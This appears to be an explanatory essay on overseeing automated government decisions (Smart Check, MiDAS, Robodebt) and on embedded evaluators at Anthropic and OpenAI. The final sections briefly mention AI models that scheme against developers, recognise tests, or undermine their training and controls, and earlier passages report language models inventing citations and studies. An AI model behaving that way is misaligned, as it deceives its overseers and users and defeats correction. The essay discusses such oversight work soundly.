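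Amsterdam tried to avoid all this. It chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to particular inputs, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients and their advocates. In early tests, Smart Check was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. After the developers gave some past cases more weight and others less, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. The model also looked 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

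These improvements did not hold when the city tested Smart Check on real applications from April to July 2023, with a caseworker assessing the same applications. The model flagged more people than the city had expected, was no better at choosing the right ones, and now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Part of the reversal could be chance. If a model with no bias between men and women wrongly flagged 80 people, anywhere from 31 to 49 of them could easily be women. But the city could not rule out discrimination, and the responsible official stopped the project that November.

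This pilot is the clearest example of holding the institution fixed. The same city assessed the same applications in two ways, and the model added nothing. The comparison with Rotterdam is much less controlled, because the two cities' models differed as much as their oversight did. Still, Amsterdam's testing limited the harm. Its model scored fewer than 1,600 applicants over a few months, and several employees had to examine a flagged case before anyone decided it. Rotterdam investigated thousands of people over four years. Amsterdam's capacity helped the city find out sooner that the model didn't work, but didn't fix it.

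The project cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The welfare recipients' council had objected from the start that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor who learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, suggested the money could have paid for more personal contact with people on welfare.

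Stopping the pilot didn't remove the bias from Amsterdam's welfare checks, because the city returned to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Before the model existed, more than half of the city's investigations of applications had found no wrongdoing. Perhaps neither people nor software can identify the few dishonest applicants from a form, in which case the task itself is at fault. The city was also slow to correct its public record. In the Dutch algorithm register, the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at assessing applications.

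### When a lack of capacity is an excuse

The design explanation is strongest for models like Smart Check, which failed under unusually careful supervision. For systems with fixed rules, design overlaps with policy. Michigan's agency wrote a rule that treated silence as fraud, and its contractor coded it, so the same rule could be called a design fault or an unlawful policy. In Rotterdam, by contrast, officials chose to include age in the data but did not decide how much being young should increase suspicion.

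Weak institutions best explain why faults last. In April 2014, administrative judges in Michigan began overturning fraud findings because of missing data, and the agency kept issuing automatic findings for another 15 months. But the phrase "lack of capacity" can obscure an agency's own decisions. The Michigan agency set aside several warnings that would have taken few resources to follow. One of its own lawyers said he had advised against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded", although the record doesn't establish which director received it. A consultant recommended that an examiner review the computer's proposed decisions, but the agency did not require this. The same consultant urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination", and helped write the specification for a system that could decide cases without them.

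The agency could probably have afforded the reviewers. It made about 67,700 fraud findings in the 22 months of automatic decisions, including those that people appealed. Spending two hours on each would have taken about 40 full-time staff, a tenth of the number the agency had laid off. The layoffs saved about $81,000 a year per job, so 40 reviewers would have cost roughly $3.2 million a year. The state's fund of penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to $155 million in 2016, and legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the budget, according to Michigan Public's *State review*.

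That money gave the state a reason not to look too closely, but it doesn't prove that anyone wanted false findings. Some of the penalties came from real fraud. The director who ran the agency from 2014 said she had not known of any problems with MiDAS, and she switched off the automatic findings after staff told her it was finding fraud too often. Anyone who blames policy has to be careful, because after a scandal it is easy to mistake an ignored memo for a deliberate decision.

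Policy is the better explanation when officials knew about the harm, could have stopped it at a reasonable cost, and carried on. Robodebt meets that standard, since officials had legal advice that cast doubt on income averaging, and extra reviewers would not have made it lawful. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the rule that made parents repay a whole year's money over a small gap was also a choice, and the courts upheld it. A rural hospital with no data analyst, by contrast, may have no affordable way to find out that its sepsis model is poor.

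Critics who blame faulty design accept that better design will not be enough. Two researchers who co-wrote *Against Predictive Optimization* argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that holding developers accountable requires "political will" and organised effort from regulators, academics and activists. The agencies that use the software should be held accountable too. An agency that blames a lack of staff should be able to show when it asked for more and who refused.

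## Can oversight grow as fast as automation?

An agency that gets all the staff it asks for can still fall behind, because software can increase the number of decisions much faster than anyone can hire reviewers. Robodebt raised the pace of welfare checks 52-fold. But estimating a system's error rate takes almost the same work whether it makes thousands of decisions or millions.

### How many cases an audit needs

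In a system audit, the auditor picks decisions at random, works out the right answer for each and counts the mistakes. The standard formula for the sample size is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the error rate, d is the margin of error the auditor will accept, and 1.96 gives 95 percent confidence. Nobody knows p in advance, so auditors usually assume 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of 5 percentage points, the sample size n is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 385 cases. The formula doesn't include the number of decisions, which matters only when it is small enough for a correction to reduce the sample.

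| Decisions a year | Sample needed for ±5 points | Wrong decisions if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 278 | 100 |
| 20,000 | 377 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 385 | 100,000 |

Reviewers can detect a very high error rate with a much smaller sample. In the first batch of MiDAS cases that Michigan reviewed, 93 percent of the computer's fraud findings were wrong. At that rate, a random sample of 50 would contain about 46 wrong findings, and the chance of seeing fewer than 40 is below one in a thousand. At two hours a file, one person could have reviewed the sample in three weeks.

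Rare errors are harder to measure. If about 1 percent of decisions are wrong, a margin of error of 5 percentage points is too wide to be useful, and narrowing it to half a point requires checking about 1,520 cases. An auditor who samples only flagged cases also learns nothing about the ones the system missed.

Each group the auditor wants to compare needs its own sample. Measuring eight ethnic groups to within 5 points each would take 3,080 cases, or 385 per group, and the difference between any two groups would still have a margin of about 7 points. If a group makes up 2 percent of claimants, a simple random sample would need about 19,250 people to include 385 of its members. The auditor could pick extra members of that group instead, but only if the agency records who belongs to it.

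The auditor also has to repeat the work when the software changes. At two hours a case, four audits a year of 385 cases each would occupy fewer than two full-time staff. If the vendor changed the model every week and each version got a full audit, the agency would need 22 staff. The work of auditing therefore grows with the number of systems, versions and groups, which is a problem for an agency that runs hundreds of AI tools.

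None of this helps if auditors judge cases by the same faulty rule as the software, as Michigan's staff did. Auditors need independent evidence, such as weekly wage records, and getting it may take much longer than two hours.

Correcting mistakes is harder to scale than auditing the system. In the table, the sample grows by only 107 cases while wrong decisions grow from 100 to 100,000. If errors share a cause that the agency's records identify, the agency can sometimes correct them together, as Australia did when it cancelled the averaged debts. Otherwise someone has to review each file. System audits can therefore keep up with automation even though case review can't. An agency with few spare staff should put them on audits first, and stop a bad system before it creates more errors than anyone can correct.

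### Hiring and sharing experts

Even a small audit team needs people who can scrutinize a model, and companies pay such people far more than most governments do. Governments can address this directly by raising pay. Congress exempted federal bank regulators from the ordinary civil service pay scale in 1989, and Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. Slow recruitment is another obstacle, and Cohen and colleagues propose simplifying hiring into the US civil service.

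Hiring specialists to oversee these systems would cost little compared with the systems themselves. Ten specialists at $300,000 each, including overheads, would cost $3 million a year, while Michigan paid $47 million for MiDAS. But governments can lose experts faster than they recruit them, as the FDA did in 2025. A machine-learning specialist who knows nothing about welfare law may also miss an important fault.

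Agencies can also share experts. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit used one set of basic requirements to examine nine algorithms at different public bodies, and found that six did not meet them. None of those bodies had to build its own audit team. Cohen and colleagues propose an Office of Government Integrity for the United States, with a broader role overseeing technology and data across federal agencies and disclosing misuse.

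A central team's weakness is its distance from the work. Clinical assurance laboratories would have this problem because no laboratory could set the right cut-off for every hospital. In the German agencies that Schmitz and colleagues studied, project teams often saw separate compliance units as adversaries, and some cut back a project before showing it to those units. The two sides cooperated better where oversight staff belonged to the group steering the project. Schmitz and colleagues recommend coordinating oversight centrally but spreading expertise across departments, because AI agents act too often for a distant unit to handle every event.

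### Who pays the auditor

Private auditors could add capacity quickly, but an auditor who depends on a company for the next contract has a reason to go easy on it. New York's law on hiring software created a market with this conflict of interest. The best evidence on how to fix it comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

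Each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid these auditors more for accurate reports. The assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

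New York City could do the same by charging employers a fee, choosing the auditors itself and rechecking some of their work. This would cost more than unchecked audits. Rechecking would also be harder than in Gujarat, where a second inspector can measure the same chimney. Two auditors of a hiring tool may disagree about which applicants to include and what counts as a mistake, so the city would have to settle both questions before it could tell an honest audit from a dishonest one.

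Fees on companies can also fund their regulator. American banks pay for much of their own supervision, and since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees that fund a large part of its drug reviews. Charging five frontier developers $20 million a year each would raise $100 million a year, at least ten times the funding of CAISI's predecessor in 2024. School districts and benefits offices that need to test software would get none of that money unless the law let the regulator share it.

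The FDA used industry fees to hire more reviewers, and approval times fell by roughly half during the 1990s. In return for the fees, it accepted review deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. Still, a regulator for AI would be safer with fees fixed by statute than with fees it has to renegotiate with the industry every few years, as the FDA does.

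### Making the deployer prove its case

A regulator has less to investigate if an organisation must prove that a system works before using it. Green proposed this requirement for human review, Wang and colleagues proposed it for predictive models, and the Dutch court that stopped SyRI applied a similar principle. The requirement matters most when nobody has time to check, because an unexamined system then stays switched off until the organisation proves it is safe, rather than staying in use until the regulator proves harm.

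In April 2025 the White House budget office gave US federal agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI or stop using it. This shifts the burden of proof, but an official in the same agency can waive the safeguards. An independent reviewer still has to read the evidence, or agencies will learn to produce documents that only look complete. Regulators would also need to let small hospitals use pooled evidence for at least part of their case.

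#### Limits and stop rules

An agency can also limit automation to what its reviewers can check. If ten reviewers each have 30 hours a week for cases and a proper check takes an hour, the system should produce no more than 300 cases a week that need checking. The agency loses part of the promised savings, and applicants may have to wait. Managers will also be tempted to shorten the check. At ten minutes a case, the same reviewers could handle 1,800, so the agency also needs to set a minimum time per case or regularly test whether reviewers catch known mistakes.

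A stop rule sets in advance the result that will lead an agency to switch a system off. For example, an agency might check 50 randomly chosen decisions every week and stop the system if it finds five or more errors.

| True error rate | Chance of stopping in the first week |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 20% | 98% |

The threshold would stop a good system by mistake about once in six years, but it would almost certainly stop one with a 20 percent error rate within a week. A system with a 10 percent error rate would have an 81 percent chance of being stopped by the second week. Setting the threshold beforehand also makes it harder for officials to explain away a bad result after they have announced the savings.

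Amsterdam limited Smart Check to a pilot and ended it when the results disappointed. A regulator that controls a company's permit can impose limits on that company. After a series of crashes in San Francisco, California's motor vehicle department had the robotaxi company Cruise halve its fleet there in August 2023, and suspended its driverless permits that October. Most agencies that buy software have no outside body that can stop them, and Robodebt's budget gave its managers a strong reason to continue.

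### Using AI to check AI

If hiring can't expand case review enough, perhaps software can. A language model can read every file, compare it with the rules and pass the doubtful ones to a person. Regulators and other public bodies have begun to try similar tools, though they have published more about the time saved than about the tools' mistakes.

The FDA gave its staff a language model called Elsa in June 2025. During the pilot, one official said Elsa had cut review tasks from three days to minutes. CNN reported in July that employees had seen Elsa make up studies, and the agency replied that using it was voluntary. In September the British government said that an AI tool for finding fraud risks in new policies had cut the time needed by 80 percent in early tests. To know whether either tool improves oversight, the agencies would also have to measure how much it misses and how long staff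 spend checking its answers.

An AI tool has already damaged one audit of an automated system. Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the software behind the Targeted Compliance Framework. Chris Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited academic works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from the Amato case. Deloitte corrected it in October 2025, disclosed that it had used a language model, and refunded part of the fee. The department said the findings and recommendations had not changed. That may be right, but the invented sources give readers good reason to doubt the rest of the report.

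#### A software company that doubled its output

The best measurements of what happens when AI speeds up work that people must check come from a private company that makes business software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of code changes each completed, and by April 2026 they had done so.

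| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes, with the early-2025 level as 100 | 100 | 310 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that a person reviewed with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 changes made before, about 310 were made afterwards, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. About 99 of those 310 had no human review, compared with 11 of the earlier 100, so the number of unreviewed changes grew about ninefold. The average reviewer commented on about as many changes as before but approved twice as many without comment.

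Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. This is evidence that automation can take over some checking without a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. A fault can also remain because nobody has looked closely enough to find it.

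Software is probably also a favourable case because programmers can run automatic tests before they accept a change, and can often undo a bad one within minutes. A benefits office has no automatic test for whether a mother paid her childcare bill, and if she goes hungry for a year because of a false debt, cancelling it does not undo that harm. The firm also had generous budgets for AI tools and a lot of new code. In its older code, adopting AI raised output by only about 12 percent, which may have been due to chance, so an agency that adds AI to a 30-year-old benefits system may gain little.

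When software can't do the checking, speeding up earlier stages of work mostly lengthens the queue of work waiting to be checked. The software firm avoided a bigger backlog largely by letting AI review the changes, but a laboratory can't do that when the check is an experiment that takes months.

#### When the checker makes the same mistakes

AI checkers help less if they fail on the same cases as the system they check, or as each other. Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors and an AI checker misses 100 of them. Adding a second checker that also misses one in ten, but on unrelated cases, would leave about 10 errors. If both checkers miss the same 60 errors, at least 60 would remain. An agency that assumed the checkers were independent would then badly underestimate the number of remaining errors.

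Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one test set, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying the checker from another vendor is therefore sensible but not enough.

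People have to keep measuring the AI checker's accuracy, and they can use the sampling formula again to do it. An agency could let AI read a million files and have staff re-examine a sample of 385 that it cleared, without showing them the AI's verdicts. Staff could also insert files with known errors to find out which kinds of error the AI misses. The human work would stay roughly constant as the number of files grew, though somebody would still have to correct the errors the AI found.

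### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside testers of frontier models have often seen only the finished product. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Apollo adds that safety depends on the company's procedures as well as the model. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested. Evaluators who work inside the company could examine training records, internal tests and the way staff use new models.

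In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, promised to let independent evaluators into the company and compared them with bank supervisors. Government examiners work with the largest American banks all year, many of them from desks in the banks' own offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had started to get "employee-like access".

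EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have desks, company equipment and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR publishes its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

#### What METR found at Anthropic

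METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before, on weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), the evaluators saw far more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

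*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers between 12 August and 29 October, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Most of the team concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but they were far from certain and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

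The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Brinsa reports that the public version of the August risk report said AI had sped up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

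Because of the redactions, readers mostly have to trust METR. METR could at least describe what kind of evidence was left out and whether its conclusions depended on that evidence. Deeper access probably makes this problem worse, because evaluators then see more that the company wants to keep secret.

#### The four assessors at OpenAI

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

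Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them. Under the publication conditions quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

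METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It has also provisionally agreed to test the company's monitoring again. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, but an evaluator that might one day sell itself to the company it assesses has a conflict of interest.

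Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. The non-profit has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. An unredacted report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is useful but not the same as sending it to a regulator.

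OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The access improves on testing a finished model, but its narrow scope lets OpenAI control which problems the assessors can find.

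#### The comparison with bank examiners

| | US bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Federal law | Company's agreement | Company's agreement |
| What they can see | The bank's records, on demand | About as much as the company's risk teams | Selected models, tests and records |
| Publication | Findings usually stay confidential | METR publishes, with redactions | Transluce publishes on released models, with redactions |
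| Power to order changes | Yes, through the regulator | None | None |

METR and Transluce can tell the public what they find, which bank examiners normally can't, but they are weaker in most other ways. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, and that METR's social ties to the industry would disqualify a financial auditor. METR acknowledges the ties and has shared a research centre with staff from AI companies.

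METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so money is not its main problem. It also reported two security incidents earlier in the year, but believes nobody reached sensitive information in either. Evaluators who hold several companies' secrets will attract more attacks. They are also hard to replace, because few people can do the work.

Banking offers evidence that close supervision can help. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared similar American banks and found that the ones that got more attention from supervisors made safer loans without growing more slowly or earning less. But supervisors can find problems without getting them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's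 own review concluded that its staff had not acted forcefully enough.

AI evaluators have no enforcement powers, so their influence depends on publicity and on managers who choose to listen. Placing six evaluators at each of five frontier developers would take only 30 people, fewer than Michigan needed to review its fraud findings. A government could easily afford that, and it could also give evaluators a legal right to enter, let a regulator read what the public can't, and stop a company from ending the arrangement after a bad report. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence.
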